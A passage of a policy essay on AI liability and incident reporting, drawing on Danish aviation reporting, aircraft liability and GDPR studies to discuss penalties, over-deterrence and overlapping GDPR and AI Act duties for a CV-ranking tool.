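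Punishment can also discourage the reports that inspectors rely on to find mistakes and get them corrected. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers and pilots could report their own mistakes in confidence and without penalty, except for gross negligence and similar cases. Reports from controllers then rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. The increase does not prove that accidents became less common.

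The effect of liability depends on who can prevent the harm. In 1994 the United States exempted makers of small aircraft from most liability for aircraft over 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that an aircraft was less likely to have an accident once the exemption applied to it, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Employers who use an AI system to rank job applicants can also make it safer by being careful, which is a reason not to place all the liability on the vendor. Applicants have no such control over the ranking, so the aircraft finding is no reason to deny them a claim.

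### Cost, over-deterrence and duplicated rules

Some evidence also supports critics of strict enforcement. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and that new releases fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have relied on careless use of data, but others would have been useful, and people cannot complain about a product that never appeared. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found a more mixed pattern in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993). At moderate levels, higher liability costs went along with more research spending, as companies looked for safer designs, but spending fell when those costs were very high.

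A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI had something to report to Australia because it had searched its old records. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report and could not have missed a deadline. Legislators can reduce this incentive by treating a fault more leniently if the company found and reported it, and by separately penalizing companies that fail to monitor their systems. They should also keep the list of reportable incidents short, because an authority that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss an important one.

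Companies reasonably complain that reporting rules overlap. If a thief steals applicants' files through a weakness in the CV-ranking tool, the employer has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority under the GDPR, while the vendor may have 15 days to notify a different authority under the AI Act. Legislators have removed some of this duplication. A provider that already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws needs to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act, and the 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit certain duties where product safety law protects people equally well. A single form that reaches every relevant authority would save companies more work without weakening protection. Exempting the vendor from reporting under the AI Act because it already answers to the data protection authority would be a mistake, because a tool can rank carers low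 without there being a data breach to report.
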